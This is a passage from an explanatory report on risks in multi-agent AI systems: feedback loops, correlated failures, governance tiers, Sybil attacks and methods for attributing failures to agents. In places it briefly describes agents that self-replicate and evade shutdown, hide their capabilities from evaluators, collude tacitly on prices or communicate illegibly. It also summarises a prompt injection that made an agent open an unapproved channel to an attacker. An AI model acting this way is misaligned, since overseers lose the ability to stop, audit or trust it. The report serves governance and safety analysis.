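In tacit collusion, prices tend to settle. In a feedback loop they can keep moving, because each agent's reaction changes what the others see next. Suppose Firm B's price for a pallet rises from £100 to £101. Buyers' agents expect further increases and order early, which is sensible for each of them. If the extra orders push the price up by another £0.50, and that increase leads to one of £0.25, the loop dies out after a total rise of about £2. In general, if each increase is g times the one before and g is less than 1, then

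total rise = first rise / (1 − g)

If g is 1.1 instead, each increase is 10% larger than the last, and the first ten add up to about £16. The price keeps climbing until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers running out of money or storage space. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2011 case in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

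The best-known financial example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Herding is a feedback loop in which agents follow the crowd instead of their own information. In Darius and colleagues' account, some trading agents buy after good news, and the price rises slightly. Others buy because the price is rising. The rise becomes news and attracts more buyers, until the price has little to do with the asset's value.

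Simulated markets of language-model agents can produce this pattern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) examined smaller markets, some with a single model and others with a mixture, over 20 rounds, with each round's price feeding into the next. Trading tended to be heaviest around the price peak, which suggests that the additional trading accompanied the mispricing and did not correct it.

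Other experiments suggest the opposite. In a Federal Reserve study covered by the same survey, language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders and "noise" traders, whose orders do not reflect what the asset is worth. As language-model traders replaced the noise traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The language-model traders' agreement helped because the information they shared was accurate. If that information were wrong, the same agreement would presumably move the price away from the asset's true value.

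These results may be compatible. An agent that ignores the crowd isn't herding, but if thousands of agents use the same model and read the same news, they can separately reach the same conclusion and all sell at once, and a test for copying would not detect this. The survey also mentions a simulation in which similar prompts were enough to make agents' trading correlated.

The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but how often it does so in real markets is unknown. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, treats flash crashes and tacit collusion among such agents as plausible risks.

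### When many agents share the same weakness

Agents can also fail together without reacting to one another at all, because they depend on the same model, tool or host. Suppose each of two agents fails with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures. If r is 0, one agent's failure has no bearing on the other's. If r is 1, they always fail together. Then

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

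The first term is the chance that two independent agents fail at the same time, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each agent fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If r is 0.5, both fail about 2.6% of the time, or once in 38. Testing each agent separately would show the same 5% failure rate in either case.

Suppose a failure by either of Firm A's two agents means sending an order the firm doesn't need. If each order is for 300 pallets, the warehouse overflows only when both agents fail, so a correlation of 0.5 between their failures makes an overflow about ten times as likely. If each order is for 600, either failure is enough. Correlation then reduces the chance of an overflow from 9.75% to about 7.4%, because some failures that would have come on separate days now coincide. But more of the overflows leave 800 pallets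 without a space instead of 200. Correlation does the most damage where a system can absorb one failure but not two, or where one agent is supposed to back up another.

Correlation between customers' failures also matters to Firm B. If 100 customers each over-order on 5% of days, Firm B receives an average of five excess orders a day, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the daily number usually stays close to five, with a standard deviation of about 2. If every pair of customers has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 15, with few excess orders on most days and dozens on some. Firm B can plan for the first pattern much more easily than the second.

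For the warehouse mistake, the correlation between Firm A's agents is probably close to 1, because the same model misreads the same label. Switching one agent to another company's model might not help much, because the label is ambiguous to any reader and different models often make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Choosing the best available models may therefore reduce the variety of their mistakes. The study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas r measures whether they fail at the same time. Both measures matter to Firm A because if its agents failed together but one ordered too much and the other too little, the mistakes would partly cancel out.

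*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Shared errors aren't the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since a majority of weaker models can outvote a stronger one even if their errors are unrelated. Still, anyone who treated the models' agreement as confirmation would often have been misled.

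*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier work on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from a separate study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

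None of these numbers can be used as r for Firm A, because none measures failures in ordering stock. Together they suggest that a second model is less independent of the first than its different name and maker imply. The same problem affects auditors who use the model they are auditing.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of models, monitoring for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. But variety has drawbacks. Their driving models failed because they had learned different conventions, and Lee's mixed markets were not reliably more competitive. For Firm A, having a clerk count the pallets is probably still a better check than using a second model.

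### A power grid and a welfare office

Darius and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in two scenarios. The first is a future electricity grid in which household agents buy and sell power from rooftop panels and batteries. Other agents combine many homes into a "virtual power plant" that trades on the wholesale market, and others help run national grids and the connections between countries.

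A favourable forecast for renewable energy could start a wave of buying among the trading agents, and sellers' agents could then keep prices high through tacit collusion. The market becomes harder to predict if some agents bet against the trend and others send false signals to profit from it. Agents might also develop efficient ways of communicating that human operators can't interpret. If a fault or an attacker disrupted this communication, the agents could fail to coordinate and cause a blackout.

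The evidence for these steps is uneven. Darius and colleagues cite research on herding in oil markets and a simulation of tacit collusion between operators of electric-car chargers. The path from unreadable messages to a blackout is more speculative, because it requires several failures in a row and assumes that grid operators would let agents coordinate in ways the operators couldn't inspect.

In the second scenario, citizens' agents apply for welfare benefits and government agents assess the applications. One agent labels an applicant "high risk", perhaps because of the neighbourhood the person lives in. Agents at other offices receive the label without the reasoning behind it. They rely on similar data, so they reach the same conclusion, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Officials then check these applicants more often and find more violations, which appears to justify the label.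 The result is implicit social scoring, a ranking of citizens that nobody designed.

The scenario begins with a faulty label, but a later part of it doesn't depend on another error being passed along. People who face constant checks may apply for fewer benefits. The government's system treats the decline as a fall in need, and officials reduce the budget. Support shrinks while need stays the same, even though the applicants are only avoiding trouble and the officials are following their data.

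Darius and colleagues base part of this scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. SyRI makes the biased label believable, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario because it was a single system. Darius and colleagues know of no system of interacting agents in use in welfare.

Both scenarios describe possible risks without measuring how often they would occur. Darius and colleagues call their study exploratory and state that the welfare risks may not materialise. The scenarios are most useful for suggesting audit questions. For instance, an auditor of a welfare system could contact people who have stopped applying and ask whether they still need help.

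### Are these just old problems?

One could object that none of this is new. Competitors matched one another's prices and traders followed the crowd long before language models existed. Linked networks also failed together. Darius and colleagues note that in Italy's 2003 blackout, a failure in the power grid spread to the communication system the grid depended on, which made the blackout worse. In the Federal Reserve experiments, the people herded more than the agents did. Some older algorithms also keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that when two sellers used UCB, a standard learning method, prices stayed near the maximum allowed. On this view, regulators already have suitable tools in competition law, trading halts and standards for power grids.

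Hammond and colleagues reply that AI changes the networks in which these problems occur. Developers can copy agents easily, so networks can be larger. Agents exchange information and act faster than people. They are also general enough to connect with many kinds of system, so networks can be denser.

The experiments give some support to the point about speed. In most of Lee's combinations, prices that settled did so within about 30 rounds. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, markets of older algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices. If firms changed prices once a day, 30 rounds would take a month and 100,000 would take more than 270 years. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different markets and the prices settled at different levels. But it suggests that language models could bring these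 effects to ordinary shops, where older software would not have had time to learn unless it was trained in advance.

The argument about identical copies seems stronger. Two human buyers may both misread a label, but their habits and experience differ, so one may notice what the other misses. Copies of one model vary much less, and a single update can change them all on the same day. The claim about scale has the least evidence, because researchers have not yet measured these effects among agents in live markets.

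The objection is therefore right about the mechanisms, but existing safeguards may still be insufficient. A halt that gives human traders time to think may do little if every agent resumes with the same model and information. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring operators to stagger model updates and to pause interactions when behaviour exceeds set limits. But someone must have the power to impose such a pause. A stock exchange can halt trading because the orders pass through it. Firm A, Firm B and their competitors have no common operator, so if their agents entered a price loop, each firm could stop only its own agents.

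## Who can intervene when agents cross organisational lines

Whether anyone can stop a harmful outcome depends largely on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure and no common authority governs them.

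One firm can be in all three tiers at once, because the tiers describe links between agents. Firm A alone governs its purchasing and restocking agents. Its dealings with Firm B may fall under a supply contract, and either buying agent might also look for a cheaper seller on the open web.

### What a deployer can reach

Each tier keeps the failures of the one before and adds more, while the deployer controls a smaller part of the system.

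| | One firm governs every agent | Several firms share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployer can see | Every agent's instructions, messages and logs | Its own agents, and whatever the rules make others disclose | Its own agents, and how strangers' agents behave towards them |
| What it can change | Any agent, permission or link | Its own agents; the shared rules only with others' consent | Its own agents, and which strangers they may deal with |
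| What it can shut down | The whole system | Its own agents | Its own agents |
| Failures that become possible | Misread handoffs, spreading errors, false agreement, leaks of one user's data to another | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, exhausted shared resources, deals that one side can't undo | False identities, compromised public tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown |
| Who holds the safeguards | The deployer | The deployer, the parties to the agreement and the operator of the shared infrastructure | The deployer for its own agents; for the rest, whoever builds and adopts voluntary standards |

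The middle column covers very different arrangements. Shared rules combine an agreement, which sets obligations and ways to settle disputes, with infrastructure such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a platform may set them. A marketplace that can suspend a seller's agent has the power to intervene, but two firms with a contract and no common platform may have nobody who can act in time. An auditor who knows only that a deployment is federated can't tell who could have stopped a failure.

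Shared rules can work well without a single controller. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. No framework for agents is as well developed yet.

A firm normally enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, but it can also enter one without noticing. If Firm B replaces a sales clerk with an agent, the messages Firm A receives may look the same as before, even though Firm A's agents are now dealing with an agent it doesn't govern. An outsider can also cause an agent to cross an organisational line. Zenity Labs, a security research group, planted instructions in text that an agent would read. These led the agent to open a Telegram connection that its deployer had never approved and accept messages from an attacker's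 bot.

### Who could have stopped the pallets

Suppose an order becomes binding on Firm A once the approver's two-hour window has passed. Since either order of 600 pallets would overfill the warehouse, someone has to stop both. The people able to do so depend on the tier:

| Supplier | Who could halt the orders within two hours | Who could halt them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A depot that Firm A owns | The approver; whoever runs the buying agents; the depot's manager | Firm A's managers, by keeping the pallets at the depot |
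| Firm B, under shared rules | The approver; whoever runs the buying agents; Firm B, by declining; a platform, if its rules limit order sizes | Firm B, by agreeing to cancel; Firm A, if the contract has a cancellation period; a platform or arbitrator with power to unwind the deal |
| An unknown seller on the open web | The approver; whoever runs the buying agents; the seller, by declining | In practice only the seller, if Firm A can find out who it is |

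Firm A has the same power to prevent the orders in every row, but it loses the power to undo them as the agents deal with more distant parties. The design of the approval step therefore matters more with those parties. Under Firm A's current rule, an order goes ahead if the approver does nothing. That may be acceptable when a depot manager can still hold back the pallets, but it is risky with an unknown seller. For high-value or irreversible deals, Reid and colleagues suggest requiring explicit approval before the agent commits.

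Some safeguards that firms can share would not have helped here, such as having both firms' agents repeat the terms in a fixed format before they commit. Both agents would have confirmed 600 pallets, because they agreed on the quantity and the mistake was in how Firm A's agent had read its own stock record. A cancellation period would have been more useful because it would have given a warehouse clerk time to see the order and object.

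### Four practices that weaken at different rates

Reid and colleagues trace how four ordinary governance practices (attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation) fare from tier to tier.

Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. This control weakens least when agents deal with other firms, because a firm can always limit its own agents, although mistakes become more serious. Inside one firm, a typical failure is the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to buy asks an agent with permission to make a purchase, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The firm can prevent this by checking authority again at each purchase.

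Between firms, a similar lapse can produce a deal that one side can't cancel. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

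The most extreme failure of authorisation in open environments would be an agent that copied itself, obtained its own computing power and evaded shutdown. No party could then shut it down everywhere. Reid and colleagues discuss this as a possibility to prepare for, not as a forecast. A deployer's main defences are to use less capable models and to cap spending and the number of copies.

Attribution means finding which agents and principals caused an outcome. Firm A can record every step its agents take if each agent has its own identity, but Firm B keeps its records in its own systems, and by default nothing links the two sets. The firms could link them through a shared identity system, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each firm signs. A signature commits Firm B to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. In open environments there may be no recognised issuer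 of identities, so an agent that cheats one buyer can approach the next under another name.

Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and step in. Inside one firm, the main limit is human attention. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. Firm A might have found its approver's lapses this way before any pallets arrived.

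When agents from many firms operate under shared rules, a firm can monitor its own agents closely and still miss a pattern across the whole group, such as a hundred buyers over-ordering in the same week. Detecting such patterns requires pooling monitoring data from many participants. In open environments, agents' messages may also drift into compressed formats that people can't read, and nobody is responsible for keeping them legible.

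Evaluation, which establishes whether a system is fit for purpose, is probably affected most. Firm A can run both buying agents in a sandbox with a copy of the stock record, but it can't include Firm B's agent unless Firm B takes part. It could build a stand-in, but the result would depend on Firm A's guesses about how the real agent works. In open environments, Firm A doesn't know which agents its own will meet, and some of them may have reason to hide their capabilities. The surroundings also change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, then six months later has to compete with dozens for scarce slots.

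### One seller under a hundred names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different parties. Suppose Firm A's purchasing agent buys from an unknown seller only if at least 90% of the seller's reports in a public reputation system are good. A seller has reports from five real buyers, four of whom complained, so only 20% are good. The seller then registers 95 more identities, each of which reports a successful purchase. Now 96 of 100 reports are good, and the purchasing agent places its order.

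The obvious remedy is to tie every identity to a verified person or company and count each person or company once. The 95 false reports would then count as one, and the score would fall to two good reports out of six, or 33%. If the system also discarded sellers' reports about themselves, the score would return to 20%.

Firm A can't apply this remedy alone, because it can give its own agents credentials that others can verify but can't make the seller or the supposed reviewers carry them. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, while people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing certificates to almost anyone who ran a site. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no single party with the standing and funding to create one.

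To limit each person to one basic credential, an issuer would have to check something like state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which is hard to do on a large scale. The issuer would also need a way to tell everyone when a credential was no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

Firm A could refuse to deal with any seller that lacks a credential. This would protect the firm from the seller in the example, but the firm would also lose honest sellers without credentials, and the false reports would still mislead other buyers. Credentials are also weaker against an attacker who takes over other people's agents, because each of those agents has a genuine, separate owner. Firm A can limit its losses by capping what its agents may spend with a stranger. A marketplace with shared rules can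 do more, because it can require identity checks for entry and look for accounts that behave alike.

Some evidence suggests that one person can easily create many agents. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. Reid and colleagues treat this as a sign of fabricated identities. The ratio doesn't measure fraud, because one person can have honest reasons to run many agents, but it shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent parties.

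### How often agents meet in practice

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents deliberately, though agents did meet by chance in shared documents and code. The people they consulted came from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents. Some customer-facing systems did pass a case from one agent to the next, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the full original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, too few to estimate how common connected agents are.

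Later evidence suggests that deliberate connections between agents inside firms are becoming more common. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries and reports that systems of coordinated agents are moving beyond pilot projects. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) describes chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents that help DBS Bank prepare credit memos, but warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

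People still make the final decision in most of these accounts. Staff at DBS are responsible for the finished analysis, and none of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work up to a fixed checkpoint, where a person reviews the result. The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks where people could check the outcome and errors were limited or reversible.

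Connecting agents can also weaken attribution inside a single firm. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), the cloud data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents out of its assistant's main program and connecting them through the Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person who asked a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. Eon would choose the protocol again, but an auditor can't assume that a standard protocol records this information.

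Between firms, agents often still deal with people. Reid and colleagues report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate, within set limits, with suppliers' human negotiators. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. By contrast, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a December article from the software company Salesforce, still places bargaining between a shopper's agent and three car dealers' agents in "the near future".

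Payments are further along. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard, and the merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the transaction. The dealings between Firm A's agents and Firm B's agent in the warehouse example are therefore plausible, but probably not yet typical.

### Putting one controller back in charge

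A natural response to divided control is to restore a single point of control. Inside one firm, this could be an orchestrator, a program or agent that assigns the other agents their tasks and through which their actions must pass. Reid and colleagues include orchestrating agents among the safeguards for this tier, to keep a group on task. An orchestrator can also keep one record of what happened and provide one place to stop everything.

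At Firm A, an orchestrator would be most useful if each order were for 300 pallets, because it would see both orders and find that together they exceeded the 400 free spaces. It might not help if each order were for 600. If the orchestrator ran on the same model and misread the same label, it could cancel one order as a duplicate and approve the other, which would still overfill the warehouse. A simple program that compared the total on order with the number of free spaces would be more reliable than another agent.

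Stopping all the agents from one place also takes preparation. If an operator shuts down an orchestrator that has started other agents, those agents may carry on unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pass the shutdown on to every agent below it, and that those agents have a time limit in case the signal fails.

A central controller also brings new weaknesses. In the SafeAgents tests described earlier, attacks succeeded more often against a group under a central coordinator than against a single agent. If the controller relies on a person's approval, that person can become a bottleneck. Suppose Firm A's agents submit 60 large orders an hour and a careful check takes three minutes. One approver can check 20 an hour, so the queue grows by 40 every hour. Firm A must then slow its agents down, hire more approvers, check only the riskiest orders or accept careless approval.

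Many companies don't have a single controller even internally. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a survey in which the median company ran three orchestration platforms at once, partly because companies did not fully trust any one vendor, and 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. Moving everything to one platform might make agents easier to stop, but it would make the company more dependent on that vendor.

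The alternative is to restrict agents to fewer tools, narrow goals and fixed procedures. This works in every tier, because it acts only on the deployer's own agents, and it limits the damage when something goes wrong. It also makes the agents less flexible. Reid and colleagues note that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose possible actions nobody can list in advance, so companies narrow the agents until they fit an ordinary assessment. The narrowed agents tend to do procedural work.

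For many firms that cost may be small. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found that companies such as Adobe and Salesforce got better returns from fewer, more targeted deployments. Companies may also be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, covers a survey of companies with autonomous agents. The share that let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, though such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

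Neither remedy extends to other firms' agents. Firm A's orchestrator can't inspect Firm B's agent, stop tacit collusion among suppliers or remove false reports from a public reputation system. Restraint by one firm can even be self-defeating, because if Firm A limits its agents to leave scarce stock for others, competitors' agents can buy it. Reid and colleagues conclude that limits on a shared resource have to come from the shared rules, such as quotas that the platform enforces on everyone.

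A platform operator, like a stock exchange, can centrally control the agents that trade on it, but it can't halt agents elsewhere. If a faulty tool spread through several public registries, each operator could remove its own copy, but nobody could order all of them to act together. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange joint action, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' business to contain a failure.

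## Tracing a failure to the agents that caused it

After the warehouse overflows, Firm A has to decide what to repair. Its main evidence is the log, a record of what each agent read, wrote and did. Most attribution research has tackled a narrow version of this problem, which is to read the log of a failed run and name the one agent and the one step that caused the failure.

### Naming one agent and one step

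*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were answering questions that required searching the web, using files and reasoning. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

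Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, usually GPT-4o, judge the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

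All-at-once named the right agent most often (53.5%), and step-by-step named the right step most often (14.2%). Both figures average over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. In the short, algorithm-generated logs, step-by-step found the right step 15.3% of the time when it lacked the correct answer, which is worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, all three procedures almost never found the right step.

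One reason for the low scores is that the logs showed what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) provides 220 logs of failed runs that also include each agent's instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Given the correct answer, the best log-reading judge named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, the same judge's scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun parts of the system to test its guesses raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy. At Firm A, a log of outputs would show two orders for 600 pallets, but an investigator would need the inputs to see that both agents had read "available: 400".

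Another approach is to give the judge a better method. In DCFA, a technique that Wang, Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 (*DCFA*), a model lists possible mistakes, maps which steps depended on which, and estimates how correcting each step would have changed the result. Averaged over six models and both parts of Who&When, it found the right step 32.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the best earlier method in the test. It did much better on the short generated logs (44.8%) than on the longer hand-built ones (20.7%). DCFA also uses the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have, and the model predicts the effect of each correction without running it.

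*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best of these results on the short logs, using a method that didn't need the correct answer. With Claude Opus 5, it found the right step in 55.2% of those logs and the right agent in 71.2%. On the hand-built system, the figures were 29.3% and 63.8%. Much of the progress since 2025 probably comes from stronger models, because the original step-by-step procedure finds the right step in 42.4% of the generated logs with Opus 5, nearly three times the rate with GPT-4o.

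Attributing a failure seems much easier when only one agent is involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded single-agent runs from its tests on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the original benchmark, because methods already attribute nearly all of those failures correctly.

Unreliable judgements can still be useful in aggregate. All three procedures that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the Magentic-One agent responsible for the most failures. But an agent that takes most of the steps will tend to top such a count even if it is no more careless than the others. A similar problem arises in a benchmark of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. In that benchmark, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. This does not show that such responses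 are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way.

### What counts as the decisive step

These accuracy scores depend on which step the benchmark treats as the right answer. For Zhang and colleagues, a decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, they choose the earliest by convention. Chen and colleagues instead define the failure step as the earliest point after which every continuation fails:

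t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure

Every failed run has at least one such step, its last, because nothing can follow it. If there are several, one is the earliest, and in these benchmarks exactly one agent acts at each step. So under this definition, exactly one agent is always at fault, however many made mistakes.

Suppose nobody at Firm A can hold or cancel an accepted order. If the purchasing agent orders first, its order makes the overflow inevitable, so the purchasing agent is the culprit. The restocking agent's order would also have been enough to cause the overflow, but it is disregarded because it came second. If the restocking agent had ordered a second before the purchasing agent, it would be the culprit instead, even though both agents misread the same label.

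With the approver back in place, the overflow can still be avoided until the two-hour window closes, so the failure step moves to the approver and neither agent is the culprit. Chen and colleagues intend this result. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it. They attribute the failure to the checker because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the invented fact. This method is reasonable for finding who had the last chance to prevent a failure, but it wouldn't lead Firm A to the misread label.

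Under the other definition, whether an error is decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are also adjusted to be correct. Correcting the purchasing agent's order therefore also removes the restocking agent's mistake, and the purchasing agent's error counts as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same benchmark convention but lets the run continue after the correction. The restocking agent would still order 600 pallets and the warehouse would still overflow, so neither order would be decisive.

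Chen and colleagues' definition is especially hard to apply to agents that behave randomly. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a run that seems certain to fail may still have a small chance of recovery. If the restocking agent has a 1% chance of rereading the label and cancelling in time, the overflow is not yet inevitable. The failure step is then the point where the last such chance disappears, which may be long after the mistake that matters.

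Testing can't prove that every continuation fails. If an investigator reruns the rest of a task 20 times and it fails every time, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Replacing "every" with a cutoff for the chance of failure makes the definition usable, but the choice of cutoff can determine which agent is blamed. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% at the start, 60% after a planner's vague instructions, 92% after a researcher's wrong figure, and 98% after a checker approves it. The planner is blamed under a 50% cutoff, the researcher under a 90% cutoff, and the checker under a 95% cutoff.

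*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) suits random behaviour better. Its method repeats a step many times under the same model and settings, continues the run each time, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. An investigator could learn that the planner's instructions made failure much more likely without deciding when failure became certain. So far, the evidence that the method works comes from synthetic cases with known causes. Repeating one step at a time also misses the warehouse problem, because the other order still causes an overflow.

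### Failures without a single culprit

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents and robots, identifies three kinds of failure that can't be described by naming a single agent. All three occur in the warehouse.

Each of the two orders for 600 pallets is enough to cause the overflow on its own. Testing the orders by removing one at a time makes neither agent appear responsible, because the remaining order still causes the overflow. A judge who must name one agent has to ignore the other.

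Another cause preempted the purchasing agent's duplicate order, which reached Firm B too late to matter. The duplicate had the same content as an order that filled the warehouse, so a judge who reads only the text of the three orders has little reason to treat it differently.

The approver did not place a hold, and a log of actions may have no entry for that omission. If it has none, a method that chooses among logged steps can't select the omission as the cause. To find it, an investigator has to know that the approver was supposed to act.

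Failures involving more than one agent may be common. Du and Chen ran a team of agents on maths problems, and in 138 of 145 failures, a solver's wrong answer and a mistake by the agent that combined the answers together caused the failure. The figure is high partly because they had given the combining agent a rule that would have prevented most failures. They also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, a verifier or coordinator stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labelled the culprit.

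### How Audita grades causes

Audita is Du and Chen's method for recording agents' messages and calculating how much each agent contributed to an outcome. Before anything goes wrong, each agent signs every message it writes, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the message's intended effect, such as a delivery of 600 pallets. Software then seals the messages into a permanent record at regular intervals, so that others can detect later changes or deletions.

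Once someone has specified the outcome to investigate, Audita checks whether each message's intended effect occurred and reached that outcome. The duplicate order fails this check, so Audita excludes it. If Audita included it, preventing the overflow would seem to require removing three orders instead of two, and each real cause would look less important than it was.

Next comes the counterfactual test, which looks for a minimal set of causes, X, whose absence would have prevented the outcome. Sometimes the test works only if certain other facts, W, stay as they actually were. The grade is

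grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of causes in the set and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages or omissions receives, and an agent that belongs to no such set gets 0. The test comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's work on causation, and the grade from a measure that Halpern developed with Hana Chockler.

In the warehouse, the grades are:

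| Action or omission | What would have prevented the overflow | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's order | Removing both agents' orders | 1/2 |
| Restocking agent's order | Removing both agents' orders | 1/2 |
| Late duplicate order | Removing it would change nothing | 0 |
| Approver's missing hold | Holding both orders | 1 |
| Firm B's acceptance | Declining both orders | 1 |

The two orders form one set of two causes, so each scores 1/2. The approver's failure to hold them counts as one omission, and Firm B's two acceptances count as one action. Du and Chen intend the grade not to depend on how an author divides its output among messages, which supports this way of counting. But the grade then depends on who the author is. If both buying agents signed with the same company key, their two orders would presumably count together and score 1.

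W is empty in this case, and in all of Du and Chen's scenarios, because removing one cause never triggers another. W would matter if the restocking agent were a backup that ordered 600 pallets only when the purchasing agent had ordered nothing. Suppose the purchasing agent orders, the backup stays idle, and the warehouse overflows. Removing the purchasing agent's order wouldn't prevent the overflow, because the backup would order instead. But removing it does prevent the overflow if the test also holds the backup's order at zero. X and W each contain one item, so the purchasing agent's order scores 1/2.

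The grades in the table add up to 3. They don't have to add up to 1, because each grade measures how close something came to making the difference by itself. The approver scores 1 because a hold on both orders would have been enough to prevent the overflow. That doesn't lower the agents' grades, since each agent's order still needed only one other change to become decisive. A grade of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean half of the damage or blame.

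Shapley values, an alternative from game theory that *Causal Agent Replay* also uses, divide a fixed total among the causes. The calculation adds the causes one at a time in every possible sequence and counts how often each one completes the failure. With the two orders and the missing hold, the missing hold gets 2/3 and each order gets 1/6. If an investigator also includes Firm B's acceptance, each order's share falls to 1/12, while its Audita grade stays at 1/2. Shapley values may suit someone who has to split a bill, but they depend more than Audita grades do on which causes the investigator includes.

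### Checking a cause by running it again

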